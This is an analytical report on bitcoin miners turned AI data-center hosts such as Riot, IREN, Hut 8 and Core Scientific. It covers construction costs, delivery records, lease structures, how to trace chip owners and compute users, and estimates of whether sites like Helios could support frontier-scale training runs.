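Horizon 1 to 4 are new liquid-cooled halls at IREN's Childress mining site. IREN designed them for AI from the ground up, using the site's land and grid connection but not converting the mining halls. Riot's next project at Rockdale, 191 MW for an unnamed frontier AI developer, will also be a purpose-built data center on a mining campus with an approved grid connection.

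In a variation on this approach, Riot will prepare the land at Corsicana and deliver "powered pads", foundations with electricity ready to connect, on which the tenant will place modular computing halls. Riot signed the lease with the same unnamed developer that leased the 191 MW at Rockdale. It covers the whole campus, 910 MW on one continuous plot of 332 acres, so no room remains for mining. Riot's chief executive, Jason Les, defended the choice of a single tenant, saying that dividing the campus would complicate operations and leave less capacity to lease, according to Zacks Equity Research's *RIOT Q3 Earnings Call Highlights $38B in AI Data Center Leases* (2026). Of the projects described here, Corsicana has the most obvious potential for a very large training cluster, because one compute user could connect all of it.

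Other miners build on new land and contribute mainly their power contracts and their experience of connecting to the grid. Applied Digital did this at Ellendale. Smolaks describes the first AI building there as the company's first facility not meant for cryptocurrency, and the company kept more than 100 MW of mining running elsewhere. Hut 8's River Bend and Beacon Point are also new developments. These projects are not conversions in the strict sense, because no mine closes to make way for them. They can suit large clusters as well as new halls on a mining site can, because the designer starts with an empty plot.

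A regulator who looked only for mines whose buildings now hold GPUs would find Riot's 25 MW and IREN's 60 MW but miss the 910 MW at Corsicana.

### What a megawatt costs

Published costs range from about $2 million to $12 million per megawatt, mostly because they cover different amounts of work. The figures below are, or appear to be, per megawatt of IT capacity, and none includes the AI chips.

| Project | Cost per MW | What the figure covers |
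|---|---|---|
| Riot, earlier plan for Corsicana (October 2025) | $1.9 million | Building structure only |
| Riot, first 25 MW for AMD (January 2026) | $3.6 million | Riot's planned spending on the refit |
| Riot, Corsicana lease (November 2026) | $6 million | Site and electrical work, plus a payment towards the tenant's costs |
| Riot, 191 MW at Rockdale (November 2026) | $11–12 million | Complete Tier 3 data center |
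| Core Scientific, AMD sites (November 2026) | $11–12 million | Building the leased data centers |

The lowest figure is for what developers call core and shell. Riot planned to spend $214 million on two buildings with room for 112 MW of computing, but that did not include the full electrical and cooling systems.

Riot budgeted $89.8 million for the 25 MW AMD refit, or about $3.6 million per megawatt, according to Particle.news' *Riot Platforms Lands AMD AI Data-Center Lease After Buying Rockdale Site*. Riot later reported that it had delivered the work on budget. It also booked $28.5 million in the second and third quarters of 2026 for fitting out the tenant's space. If all of that went into the first 25 MW and came on top of the budget, the total was closer to $4.7 million per megawatt, still less than half the cost of a complete new data center. But 25 MW is a small sample, and Riot hasn't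 shown that the same price would hold for a hall full of 130 kW racks.

Riot has committed $5.5 billion to Corsicana, or about $6 million per megawatt. Its release specifies that the project's 910 MW is IT capacity, not utility capacity. Riot will spend $2 million per megawatt on site work and electrical infrastructure. The other $4 million reimburses the tenant, which buys, installs and operates the modular halls and their computers. Riot pays each installment only after Riot has delivered that phase and the tenant has begun paying rent.

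The tenant pays much more. It owes rent averaging about $1.8 billion a year, or $2 million per megawatt, whether or not it uses the capacity, and it pays for the electricity and almost all other running costs. It also covers any cost of the halls beyond the $4 million, an amount Riot doesn't disclose. The $6 million is therefore only Riot's share of the cost of Corsicana, so it isn't evidence that a modular AI campus costs half as much as an ordinary one.

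The 910 MW also looks high for the site. In October 2025 Riot had 1 GW of approved power at Corsicana, according to AllMind's *Q3 2025 Riot Platforms Inc Earnings Call* (2025). If that hasn't changed, 91% of the site's power would reach the computers, compared with about 71% across Hut 8's two campuses. Riot's previous design had 756 MW of IT capacity, or 76% of the approved power. At Epoch AI's usual ratio of 1.3 watts of site power per watt of computing, the same computers would need nearly 1.2 GW. The new modules may use little power for cooling, or the tenant may accept less backup and reserve. The tenant owes rent on all 910 MW, so it bears most of the risk that the figure is too high.

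The two estimates of $11–12 million per megawatt are the best guide to the cost of a complete data center. They come from different companies, which gives them some support, but both are forecasts for unfinished buildings. At Rockdale, Riot expects about 70% of the budget to fall under contracts with a guaranteed maximum price, where the builder normally pays any costs above the cap. If the other 30% ran over by a fifth, the whole project would cost 6% more, or about $0.7 million per megawatt.

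The chips are a separate expense and probably cost more than the building. No company in this group publishes a separate chip price per megawatt, but comparing rents with and without chips gives a rough ceiling. Core Scientific expects about $1.6 million a year per megawatt from tenants that bring their own chips, and Riot expects about $2.4 million for the 191 MW at Rockdale. Microsoft will pay IREN about $9.5 million a year per megawatt with chips included. The difference is $7 million to $8 million a year, or $35 million to $40 million over the roughly five years of the contract. That amount covers the GPUs and network as well as electricity, staff, interest and profit. Even if the chips were only half of it, they would cost $18 million to $20 million per megawatt, well above the price of the building.

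Company spending shows the same gap. IREN, which buys its own chips, spent about $5 billion on equipment and construction in the September quarter. That is nearly as much as Riot's total commitment to Corsicana, where the tenant buys the chips. Core Scientific, which owns no AI chips under its CoreWeave and AMD contracts, spent $985 million in the same quarter, including roughly $440 million for an acquisition. IREN planned to spend another $15 billion over the following nine months and still had to raise $6 billion of it, according to *IREN-Aktie springt zweistellig hoch*. A former miner that wants to own a large cluster needs far more capital than one that rents out space, and a poor credit market could keep it from buying the chips even after the hall is finished.

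### Promised dates and actual ones

Smolaks argues that existing power and a tolerance for risk let former miners move faster than much of the traditional competition. The delivery records support this claim for small refits. For large halls, they mostly show an advantage in getting power and give little sign that construction is faster.

| Project | Type of work | Promised | Latest reported result |
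|---|---|---|---|
| Riot for AMD, 25 MW | Refit | January to May 2026 | Complete by the end of June 2026 |
| IREN, Horizon 1–4 | New halls on a mining site | End of 2026 | First hall accepted in August; most of the rest due from late December to early 2027 |
| Riot, Corsicana | New buildings on a mining site | 112 MW of building structure in early 2027 | Plan replaced; 400 MW of powered pads due in September 2027 |
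| Riot, 191 MW at Rockdale | New data center on a mining site | December 2027 to June 2028 | Not yet due |
| Hut 8, River Bend | New land | Second quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |

Riot's refit for AMD is the clearest success. The company announced the lease on January 16, 2026, and delivered the first 5 MW that month, according to MarketBeat's *Riot Platforms Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). It delivered the remaining 20 MW in the second quarter. Riot describes the work as "on time and on budget," and its accounts are consistent with that. Base rent in the third quarter was $7.7 million, or $30.8 million a year, almost exactly the yearly average of the ten-year, $311 million contract. Riot finished within six months of announcing the lease, but it must have begun the work earlier, because a developer can't refit 5 MW in two weeks.

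IREN's record is more mixed. In May it reported that Horizon 1 to 4 were on track for the end of the year, but late supplies and Microsoft's design change then delayed most of the remaining capacity. Kollmann, in *IREN Stock Pops After Q1 AI Cloud Revenue Nearly Triples*, quotes co-chief executive Daniel Roberts as now targeting January 2027, or possibly the end of February, for $4 billion in annual contracted revenue. IREN owes no penalty for the design change, according to 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)2027财年Q1电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the earnings call. The delay affected the refit at Mackenzie as well as the new halls, so keeping the old building doesn't protect a schedule from late equipment.

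Core Scientific has the longest record of converting mines. It signed its first conversion contracts with CoreWeave in June 2024 and was billing for 120 MW about 18 months later. CoreWeave had signed for the full 590 MW by February 2025, so if the last part is delivered in early 2027, CoreWeave will have waited about two years for it. Core Scientific reports the five campuses as one total, which can hide a delay at a single campus, such as Denton in Texas.

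Once their power is arranged, new sites have construction schedules similar to those of converted mines. Hut 8 allowed about 16 to 18 months from the River Bend lease to the first hall, and 14 to 16 months at Beacon Point. Riot allows about 16 months for the first 96 MW at its Rockdale mine, where the grid connection already exists. This suggests that reusing a mining site doesn't make construction much faster, but these are plans, and the comparison could change because Hut 8 has yet to finish either campus.

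Corsicana shows how a company's record can look better than its planning. In October 2025, Riot planned to finish the structure of two buildings by early 2027. By April 2026 it had merged them into a single 168 MW design, and in November it dropped that design in favor of powered pads. The original deadline will never count as missed, because Riot replaced the plan before it fell due. The pads are now due in September 2027, only ten months after the lease announcement, but the tenant can't run anything until its modular halls are installed and working.

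Hut 8's December lease will be a better test of whether conversion saves time, because the company plans to finish the AI halls within seven months of signing. If it succeeds, it will have completed a project several times the size of Riot's AMD refit in about the same time.

Miners can also lose their head start when they expand, because they may have to wait for the grid operator like any other developer. In November, Core Scientific said its Pecos site remained on schedule for a first delivery in the first half of 2027, while its Hunt campus was still waiting for a grid stability assessment.

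## Finding out who owns the chips and who decides what runs on them

A finished hall looks much the same from outside no matter who controls the computers inside, and the company named on the gate may own only the land and the substation. To find out who could train a model there, an investigator has to identify the site owner, the chip owner, the compute user and, in many recent deals, a guarantor that provides the credit backstop. Converted miners use five main forms of contract, each of which assigns these roles to different companies.

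### Leasing directly to an AI developer

Riot's November 2026 lease at Corsicana has only two parties. The tenant supplies and runs the computers, so it both owns the chips and uses the computing power, unless it has a financing company buy the chips.

Riot hasn't named the tenant, but the evidence points to Anthropic. On August 10, 2026, Riot announced a 20-year lease of 191 MW at Rockdale to a "leading frontier AI lab", and Bloomberg reported the same day that the lab was Anthropic, according to The Block's *Riot Platforms stock jumps 25% after-hours on $9.1 billion AI deal* (2026). Riot says it then leased Corsicana to the same developer, so if Bloomberg is right, Anthropic is the tenant at both sites. The main uncertainty is Bloomberg's report, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

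The financing at Rockdale is consistent with that report. According to IBTimes Australia's *Riot Platforms Shares Climb 3.81%*, Riot arranged a $573 million interim loan facility from Morgan Stanley while it worked on a permanent credit backstop. Microsoft or Google would hardly need a backstop. A young private company such as Anthropic might, but so might OpenAI.

TeraWulf has a direct lease with a publicly named tenant, Anthropic. measuredai's *Neoclouds* describes the deal as worth roughly $19 billion over 20 years for a campus in Kentucky, with no neocloud between the two companies and no backstop from Google.

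### Leasing to a neocloud

Under Core Scientific's contracts with CoreWeave, the site owner, the chip owner, and the compute user are three separate parties. According to measuredai, the Denton site in Texas had more than 50,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs in March 2026, and the site in Marble, North Carolina, had about 15,000 more.

CoreWeave also pays for construction of the buildings and recovers up to $1.5 million per megawatt through credits that halve each monthly fee until they run out. The credits total $859 million across five sites. This gives CoreWeave a reason to stay but doesn't make it the owner of the sites.

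A lease to a neocloud such as CoreWeave is good evidence of who owns the chips, but it is harder to tell from the lease who uses them. Microsoft supplied about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. OpenAI has committed to spend roughly $22.4 billion with CoreWeave, Meta about $21 billion and the trading firm Jane Street $6 billion. Any of them could be running jobs at Denton. CoreWeave's company-wide figures don't show which customer uses which hall, and a customer such as Microsoft may pass the capacity on to its own cloud customers.

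CoreWeave has the same kind of arrangement with Applied Digital at Ellendale and with Galaxy at Helios in West Texas, where it has leased 526 MW of IT capacity in three phases.

### Leasing to a neocloud with a guarantor

Lenders don't want to finance a building based only on a young neocloud's promises. If a company with stronger credit guarantees those promises, the site owner can borrow against that company's credit.

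Fluidstack is the tenant at River Bend, and Hut 8 says Google's backstop covers the whole 15-year base term of the lease. According to measuredai, Google guarantees all the rent, with no disclosed cap, and its parent company, Alphabet, must add its own guarantee if Google ever accounts for less than 51% of the group's revenue. The Block reports that Anthropic is the probable user of the computing capacity.

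Fluidstack may not own the chips at River Bend, in Louisiana. The newsletter measuredai cites reporting that places TPUs, Google's own AI chips, there for Anthropic. It also describes a financing platform set up by the chip designer Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. A special-purpose company, which exists only to hold certain assets and debts, borrows about $35 billion to buy TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. These TPUs are to go into data centers in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana, the same states where Fluidstack has its sites.

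If some of those chips go to River Bend, a financing company will own them, Anthropic will decide what runs on them, Fluidstack will hold the lease and operate the data center, Hut 8 will own the site, and Google will guarantee the rent. A legal duty placed on the chip owner would then fall on a company that may have no engineers. However, the platform had not named its first site when measuredai wrote, and the matching states only suggest that it is River Bend.

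Google is also more involved than a typical guarantor, since it supplies the chips and owns about 14% of Anthropic. Under three of its other guarantees for Fluidstack, Google must take over the lease and become the tenant if Fluidstack defaults in the first six years. These arrangements don't give Google a say in what Anthropic trains.

The company that guarantees a data center's rent may not be the one that uses its chips. Ionic Digital, formed out of the bankruptcy of Celsius Mining, mined bitcoin at a site in Ward County, Texas, until late 2025 and has leased the site to the neocloud Nscale. Nscale plans to install about 104,000 Nvidia GB300 GPUs there and provide the computing to Microsoft. Nvidia paid $60 million and guaranteed the first five years of rent, up to $860.3 million, in return for warrants, which are rights to buy Nscale shares. If Nscale becomes insolvent, Microsoft may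 take over the lease within 30 days.

### Leasing to a chipmaker

Core Scientific's 530 MW agreement with AMD has two parts. On the July 2026 earnings call, transcribed in StatementDog's *Core Scientific Inc (CORZ) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, management said that AMD would itself lease about 380 MW at Pecos and Hunt in Texas and Muskogee in Oklahoma. These are triple-net leases, under which the tenant pays taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of rent. The other 150 MW or so, at Auburn in Alabama and Dalton in Georgia, will support an unnamed neocloud, and AMD will back the neocloud's credit for the full 15 years. The Next Web's *Core Scientific pivots to AMD with 2.5GW AI data-centre pact* refers to "neocloud operators", so there may be more than one.

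AMD probably won't be the final user even at the three sites it leases, because its joint announcement with Core Scientific describes the capacity as supporting "end customer deployments". AMD could own the GPUs and rent them out, or pass the space to a customer that buys and owns the GPUs. The announcement is compatible with both arrangements.

Two accounts of AMD's rights if the neocloud defaults also appear to conflict, but both can be true. *Core Scientific's $14bn AMD Deal Vindicates Its Rejection of CoreWeave* says AMD may step in but doesn't have to. Core Scientific's management said on the call that the agreements include no "equity step-in rights". A guarantor that steps into a lease becomes the tenant, whereas an equity right would let it take a share of the landlord's project. The text of the credit support agreement would settle what rights AMD has.

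Hut 8's Beacon Point campus may have an even longer chain of companies. Hut 8 described the tenant of all 704 MW only as a "high-investment-grade" company that would install its own computing equipment. *Anthropic signs $35B cloud deal with Nvidia-backed provider* (De Andres, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia holds the lease. The neocloud Lambda is to use the site to supply Anthropic under a $35 billion contract.

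Anthropic's involvement is better supported than Nvidia's lease. *Anthropic seals $44 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, cites a person familiar with the matter on Lambda's contract with Anthropic and Hut 8's role, but attributes the report of Nvidia's lease to the Journal. Either Nvidia or Lambda could own the chips. The Journal put the facility at about 350 MW, which matches one of Hut 8's two 352 MW leases there. The other half of the campus has the same tenant, but no report has identified who will use it.

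### Renting out the miner's own GPUs

IREN buys the chips itself. In November 2025 it signed a five-year, $9.7 billion contract to supply Microsoft with GB300 GPUs across 200 MW at Childress, with 20% paid in advance, according to AllMind AI's *IREN Q1 2026 Earnings Call*. Its second large contract is with Nvidia, and CNA reported in November 2026 that IREN had 13 other customers. Pulse 2.0's *IREN* names several that signed recently, including the AI developers Cohere and Perplexity, and mentions an unnamed "leading frontier AI lab".

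A contract like Microsoft's with IREN doesn't always show who the final user is. Microsoft can run its own models on IREN's GPUs or use them to serve its cloud customers. measuredai also lists Fluidstack, which supplies computing to others, as an IREN customer.

IREN also has limited freedom in how it uses the GPUs it owns. TheEnergyMag reports that customers' prepayments under recent contracts covered 45% to 55% of the cost of the GPUs. Customers can also change the design of the halls, as Microsoft did at Childress. By August 2026, IREN had largely sold out its capacity for the year, and it couldn't take those GPUs back to train its own model without breaking its contracts. It could use any unsold GPUs, and it will still own the contracted ones when the five-year contracts end.

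How much IREN can see of a customer's work depends on the service it sells. In bare-metal rental, the customer rents whole servers, installs the operating system, controls the user accounts and decides which jobs to start. The provider maintains the hardware, so it can usually see temperatures, faults, power use and the volume of network traffic, but it doesn't normally see the customer's data or model.

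In a managed service, the provider also runs the system software, including the scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines. The provider can see which account started a job, how many GPUs the job uses and how long it has been running, and can stop it. From these records, the provider could recognize a very large training run without looking at the data, but might not be able to tell what the model was for.

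IREN is moving toward managed services. In May 2026, it announced that it was buying Mirantis, whose software and staff would help it deploy and operate computing for customers, and it linked the purchase to delivery of the Nvidia contract. Microsoft already has its own cloud software and probably wants machines it can run itself, while a small AI company may prefer to leave that work to IREN. How much IREN knows about the jobs in each hall could therefore range from a great deal to almost nothing, depending on the customer.

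### What the site owner can see and control

The table shows the usual arrangement under each type of contract, based on who runs which equipment. An individual lease can give the site owner more or fewer rights.

| Contract form | Power draw the owner can see | Physical access | Power the owner can cut | Whose identity the owner knows | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct lease | Whole campus or each hall | Limited where the tenant runs the halls, as at Corsicana | Campus or hall | The developer, normally also the user | Not visible |
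| Lease to a neocloud | Each hall, sometimes each row of racks | Owner often runs building security; neocloud controls its racks | Hall or row | The neocloud, but not always its customers | Not visible |
| Lease with a guarantor | As for other neocloud leases | As for other neocloud leases | Hall or row | The neocloud and guarantor, and often the intended user | Not visible |
| Lease to a chipmaker | Campus or each hall | Less under a triple-net lease | Campus or hall | The chipmaker, but not always its customers | Not visible |
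| Miner owns the GPUs | Each server | Full | Each server | The direct customer | Job records in a managed service; little under bare metal |

Power draw can be a clue to the workload. Because the GPUs in a large training run calculate and exchange results in step, the hall's power use can rise and fall in a regular rhythm. The power use of a service that answers users' questions is more likely to follow the time of day. A site owner with a fast meter might be able to tell the two apart, but a monthly electricity bill is too coarse. Operators also smooth out the swings with batteries and software, because the swings can disturb the grid. Even a clear rhythm wouldn't show which model the tenant was training.

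Site owners usually know roughly which chips a tenant will install, because they have to provide the right power and cooling. Core Scientific has described how CoreWeave's halls moved from Nvidia's H100 to its GB200 and then GB300 systems in barely two years, although Core Scientific owns none of these systems. A site owner could therefore give a regulator the tenant's legal name, the megawatts in use and the generation of chips, which is enough to estimate the largest possible cluster.

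Who may enter a data hall depends partly on whether the agreement is a lease or a license. A lease generally gives the tenant exclusive possession, and the landlord enters on agreed terms. A license lets a customer use space that the owner continues to run. measuredai describes CoreWeave's payments to Core Scientific as license fees, which suggests that Core Scientific has kept more control of its buildings than Riot will have at Corsicana. But MarketBeat and Core Scientific both call the contracts leases, and neither term is enough to establish what the contracts permit.

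A hosting company may be able to cut a tenant's power without having the right to do so. Riot could shut down the entire Corsicana campus by opening a few breakers in its high-voltage equipment, but it would risk losing the contract if it did this without permission under the lease or an order from an authority. Hut 8's chief executive, Asher Genoot, told Reuters that the first Beacon Point lease was "take-or-pay" with "no termination for convenience", according to CNA's *Hut 8 signs about $10 billion AI data center lease in Texas*. The tenant owes rent even for capacity it leaves idle and can't leave just because its plans have changed. These terms protect Hut 8's income but don't give it a right to inspect or stop the tenant's computing.

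### Identifying an unnamed tenant

Hut 8 announced a lease on December 1, 2026, without naming the tenant, the site or a guarantor, so the lease is a good test of how much can be learned from public evidence.

The best evidence that the lease exists is Hut 8's 8-K, the form on which listed companies must report important new contracts to the US securities regulator within four business days. *Hut 8 signs 18-year $7.2B lease with frontier AI developer* (secwatch.observer, 2026) summarizes the filing and shows that Hut 8 reported the lease under item 1.01, which covers a "material definitive agreement". A false statement there could bring penalties and lawsuits, so the lease's stated length, value and capacity are about as certain as public information can be.

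The filing is much less useful for finding the tenant's name. A company may have to publish an important contract with a later filing, but the rules allow it to black out some sensitive details. The remaining names can also be uninformative, because the landlord will be a Hut 8 project subsidiary and the tenant may also use a subsidiary. Fluidstack, for example, has a separate legal entity for each of its five US leases.

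Hut 8's notice almost certainly concerns the site in Vega, Texas. American Bitcoin expects to receive $243.4 million for removing the mining machines covered by the notice, and Coin Insider's *American Bitcoin Agrees to Up to $460.7 Million Buyout With Hut 8* lists exactly that amount for Vega. The next largest amount among the four sites is $74.8 million.

The AI lease very likely concerns Vega too, though this is a further inference. The capacities match, as Protos' *Hut 8 serves 'removal notice' to Trump-linked American Bitcoin* also points out, and Hut 8 gave the notice on November 27, only four days before announcing the lease. Unless the companies agree to an extension, the site should be empty by January 11, 2027, which would give Hut 8 up to five and a half months to meet its target date.

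Guarantees can narrow the list of possible tenants. In July 2026, Hut 8 stated that investment-grade companies leased or backed all of its contracted AI capacity. It described the Beacon Point tenant as "high-investment-grade" but did not describe the December tenant that way. Hut 8 would have good reason to advertise a tenant with the credit of Google, Meta or Microsoft, so the omission is slight evidence that the tenant is a private AI developer. If Hut 8 later sells bonds to pay for the project, the bond documents and credit-rating reports should include more detail about who guarantees the rent. Fitch rated the notes for River Bend, for example.

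Once the site is known, building and air permits can show what is being built and when, but the applicant is often the landlord or a contractor. Tax records may be better for identifying the operator. Ionic's lease in Ward County requires Nscale to apply for "Qualified Operator" status under Texas's tax rules for data centers, which gives the state an operator's name. County records are less promising, since measuredai found Fluidstack "nearly invisible" in them at Fluidstack's own sites. Few of the ownership details collected in the Texas audit are likely to become public.

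The parties' advisers sometimes name their clients too. In *Fluidstack Announces $7 Billion Data Center Lease With Hut 8* (2025), the law firm Cooley says it advised Fluidstack on the River Bend lease. This is first-hand evidence from the tenant's side, but it confirms only who signed the lease, not who will use the chips.

For other unnamed tenants, most of the names have come from the press. Bloomberg named Anthropic on the day Riot announced the Rockdale lease, but the reports about Lambda and Anthropic at Beacon Point appeared nearly four months after Hut 8's first announcement in May. Stories like these rely on anonymous sources, so they deserve more confidence when two newsrooms have their own sources for the same fact or when a later filing matches the details. Anthropic declined to comment on the Lambda story and the other companies didn't immediately respond, neither of which confirms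 it.

Anthropic is the most likely candidate for the December lease. Hut 8 announced a partnership with Anthropic and Fluidstack in 2025, which measuredai puts at up to 2.3 GW, and according to press reports, Anthropic is a user of both Hut 8 campuses. The December agreement also provides for possible further deployments at other Hut 8 sites, which would fit a growing relationship. But any frontier developer short of computing power would want 200 MW by mid-2027. The evidence justifies checking Anthropic first but is too weak to support naming it in a public register.

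### The main contracts

The table groups selected contracts by form, as of the beginning of December 2026. Megawatt figures are contracted IT capacity except where marked, and much of that capacity is still under construction. "Unclear" means the public evidence fits more than one possible owner or user.

| Site owner and site | Tenant or customer | Chip owner | Compute user |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct lease to an AI developer** | | | |
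| Riot, Corsicana (910 MW) | Unnamed; Anthropic by inference | Tenant | Tenant |
| Riot, Rockdale (191 MW) | Unnamed; reported to be Anthropic | Tenant | Tenant |
| TeraWulf, Kentucky | Anthropic | Unclear | Anthropic |
| Hut 8, probably Vega (about 200 MW of utility capacity) | Unnamed frontier developer | Unclear | Probably the tenant |
| **Lease to a neocloud** | | | |
| Core Scientific, five sites (590 MW) | CoreWeave | CoreWeave | CoreWeave's customers |
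| Galaxy, Helios (526 MW) | CoreWeave | CoreWeave | CoreWeave's customers |
| Applied Digital, Ellendale | CoreWeave | CoreWeave | CoreWeave's customers |
| **Lease to a neocloud with a guarantor** | | | |
| Hut 8, River Bend (245 MW) | Fluidstack; Google guarantees | Unclear | Reported to be Anthropic |
| TeraWulf, Lake Mariner (366 MW) | Fluidstack; Google guarantees | Unclear | Probably Anthropic |
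| Cipher, Barber Lake | Fluidstack; Google guarantees | Unclear | Possibly Anthropic |
| Core Scientific, Auburn and Dalton (about 150 MW) | Unnamed neocloud; AMD guarantees | Probably the neocloud | Unclear |
| **Lease to a chipmaker** | | | |
| Core Scientific, Pecos, Hunt and Muskogee (about 380 MW) | AMD | Unclear | AMD's customers |
| Riot, Rockdale (50 MW) | AMD | Unclear | Unclear |
| Hut 8, Beacon Point (704 MW) | Reported to be Nvidia | Nvidia or Lambda | Anthropic for about half, according to press reports |
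| **Miner owns the GPUs** | | | |
| IREN, Childress, Horizon 1–4 (200 MW) | Microsoft | IREN | Microsoft or its customers |
| IREN, Childress, refitted halls (60 MW of data centers) | Nvidia | IREN | Unclear |

Riot has delivered 25 MW of its 50 MW for AMD and is building the rest. Pulse 2.0's *Riot Platforms Signs 241MW Of AI Data Center Leases* gives target dates of November 2026 for 10 MW of the unfinished capacity and May 2027 for the other 15 MW.

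Of the eight companies in the table, only IREN clearly owns tens of thousands of GPUs from the generations that leading developers now use. Much of its fleet wasn't yet earning money in the autumn. Its annualized AI revenue in the September quarter was a fifth of its target for early 2027. Bitdeer's GPU rental business is much smaller.

Neoclouds own or plan to own GPU fleets of similar size on miners' land. CoreWeave had about 65,000 GPUs at two of Core Scientific's sites in March 2026, and Nscale plans to install 104,000 at a single former Bitcoin mine in Ward County.

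## Calculating whether a site could train a frontier model

Whether a fleet as large as CoreWeave's at Core Scientific's sites could train a frontier model depends on how fast the chips are, how much of that speed the software can use and how long the run lasts. A formula with four terms gives a rough answer:

Training computation = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × fraction of peak achieved × seconds

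A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. The totals are written in powers of ten, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues also describe a method that calculates the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of training data. Developers of closed models rarely publish either number, so outsiders can usually apply only the hardware formula.

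### Where the four values come from

Chip owners sometimes publish how many chips a site has. SpaceX reported about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors in the first cluster at Colossus 2, its AI data center in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). More often, an analyst has to estimate the number from the site's power supply. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies a chip's rated power by 1.82 to include the power used by the hardware around it. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so it needs about 1.3 kW of IT capacity, and one megawatt of IT capacity can run nearly 800 of them.

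Most sites now hold newer chips than the H100, so Epoch AI expresses each site's computing power in H100-equivalents. According to its *FAQ*, it divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. A GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so Epoch AI's estimate of 126,000 for Core Scientific's Denton site in March 2026 implies about 50,000 GB200s. This agrees with measuredai's count, though both may come from the same company statements.

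The manufacturer's specification sheet gives the peak speed, but the figure can be too high for ordinary training. Nvidia advertises 360 × 10^15 FLOP per second for a rack of 72 GB200s in 16-bit arithmetic, which assumes the chips can skip half the numbers because they are zeros. Ordinary training doesn't allow this. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) halves the advertised figure and divides by 72 to get 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second per GPU.

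The estimate also depends on numerical precision. A chip runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but using 8-bit numbers can make training less stable. An H100 has a peak of 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second at 8 bits and about 0.99 × 10^15 at 16 bits. At the more cautious 16-bit rate, each H100-equivalent counts as about 10^15 FLOP per second.

No large run reaches the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Engineers call the fraction of the peak that a run achieves its model FLOP utilization. They calculate it by multiplying the number of tokens (word fragments) the cluster processes per second by the FLOP needed per token, then dividing by the hardware's peak. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the FLOP per token as roughly six times the model's number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.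 Two of the six are the multiplication and addition for each parameter when the model makes a prediction, and the other four are used to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% utilization as typical for large distributed runs, and the *Hitchhiker's Guide* advises engineers to aim above 40%. Some recent runs do much worse. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% on Nvidia's B300 GPUs in steady operation, and 18% including the slow periods after restarts. A competent team can reasonably plan on 35% but may not reach it.

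The last term is the length of the run, which the developer chooses. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects runs longer than about nine months to be uneconomic, because a developer who started later could use better chips and methods.

### Helios as a worked example

Galaxy's former mine at Helios has one large AI building in the first phase of its lease to CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *Coreweave Helios* (2026), updated in July, estimates that the site has 160,000 H100-equivalents on 132 MW of IT capacity, made up of Nvidia B200 chips. At 35% of peak for 90 days, the calculation is:

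160,000 × 0.99 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP

The number of chips is inferred from satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings. Epoch AI's latest image, from June 17, showed a finished building with construction still under way around it. Epoch AI described the site as "operational" on the assumption that CoreWeave would have all its chips running by August 30, so the description was partly a forecast.

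The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Training computation |
|---|---|
| Base case: 160,000 H100-equivalents, 35% of peak, 90 days | 4.3 × 10^26 |
| 18% of peak, as in the Beam run with restarts | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 50% of peak | 6.2 × 10^26 |
| 30 days | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 270 days | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| One-third fewer chips | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| Half as many chips again | 6.5 × 10^26 |
| 8-bit arithmetic at the same 35% | 8.6 × 10^26 |

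The two rows for the number of chips reflect Epoch AI's margin of error. In a June 2026 analysis, Epoch AI expected the true capacity of a site below the record to be within a factor of 1.5 of its estimate about 80% of the time. The 8-bit result is probably too high, because 8-bit arithmetic is faster but memory and network links are not, so chips tend to reach a smaller fraction of their peak speed.

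With one-third fewer chips running at only 18% of peak performance, Helios would reach about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The total would fall below 10^26 only if the run were also much shorter. The site could therefore probably pass 10^26 in three months if the chips are installed and all used for the same run.

### Comparing Helios with the largest known runs

The largest run with a published estimate is Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. In September 2026, a summary on Epoch AI's website still listed it as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, although parts of the summary were out of date by then. In the base case, Helios would need about 104 days to match that run.

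Comparing chip-hours gives a shorter time. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which Helios could supply in 64 days. The two answers differ because Epoch AI's figures imply that xAI achieved about 57% of the chips' 16-bit peak, which would be unusually high. xAI may have used 8-bit arithmetic for part of the work, or one of the estimates may be wrong. Epoch AI calls xAI's public statements "often vague". By these two calculations, Helios, a former bitcoin mine, could match the largest known training run in about two to three and a half months.

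The undisclosed training runs of 2026 are probably larger. There appear to be no comparable published estimates for that year's closed models, only informal guesses. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* guesses that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP to train. Helios would need nine months for a run of that size, about the longest that Epoch AI considers worthwhile.

The historical trend suggests an even larger gap. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Extrapolating from Grok 4 at that rate gives a training run of about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, more than ten times the Helios figure. Completing such a run in 90 days at 35% of peak would take about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, more than any single site has. Developers may be training for longer, across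 several sites or at lower precision, or growth may have slowed.

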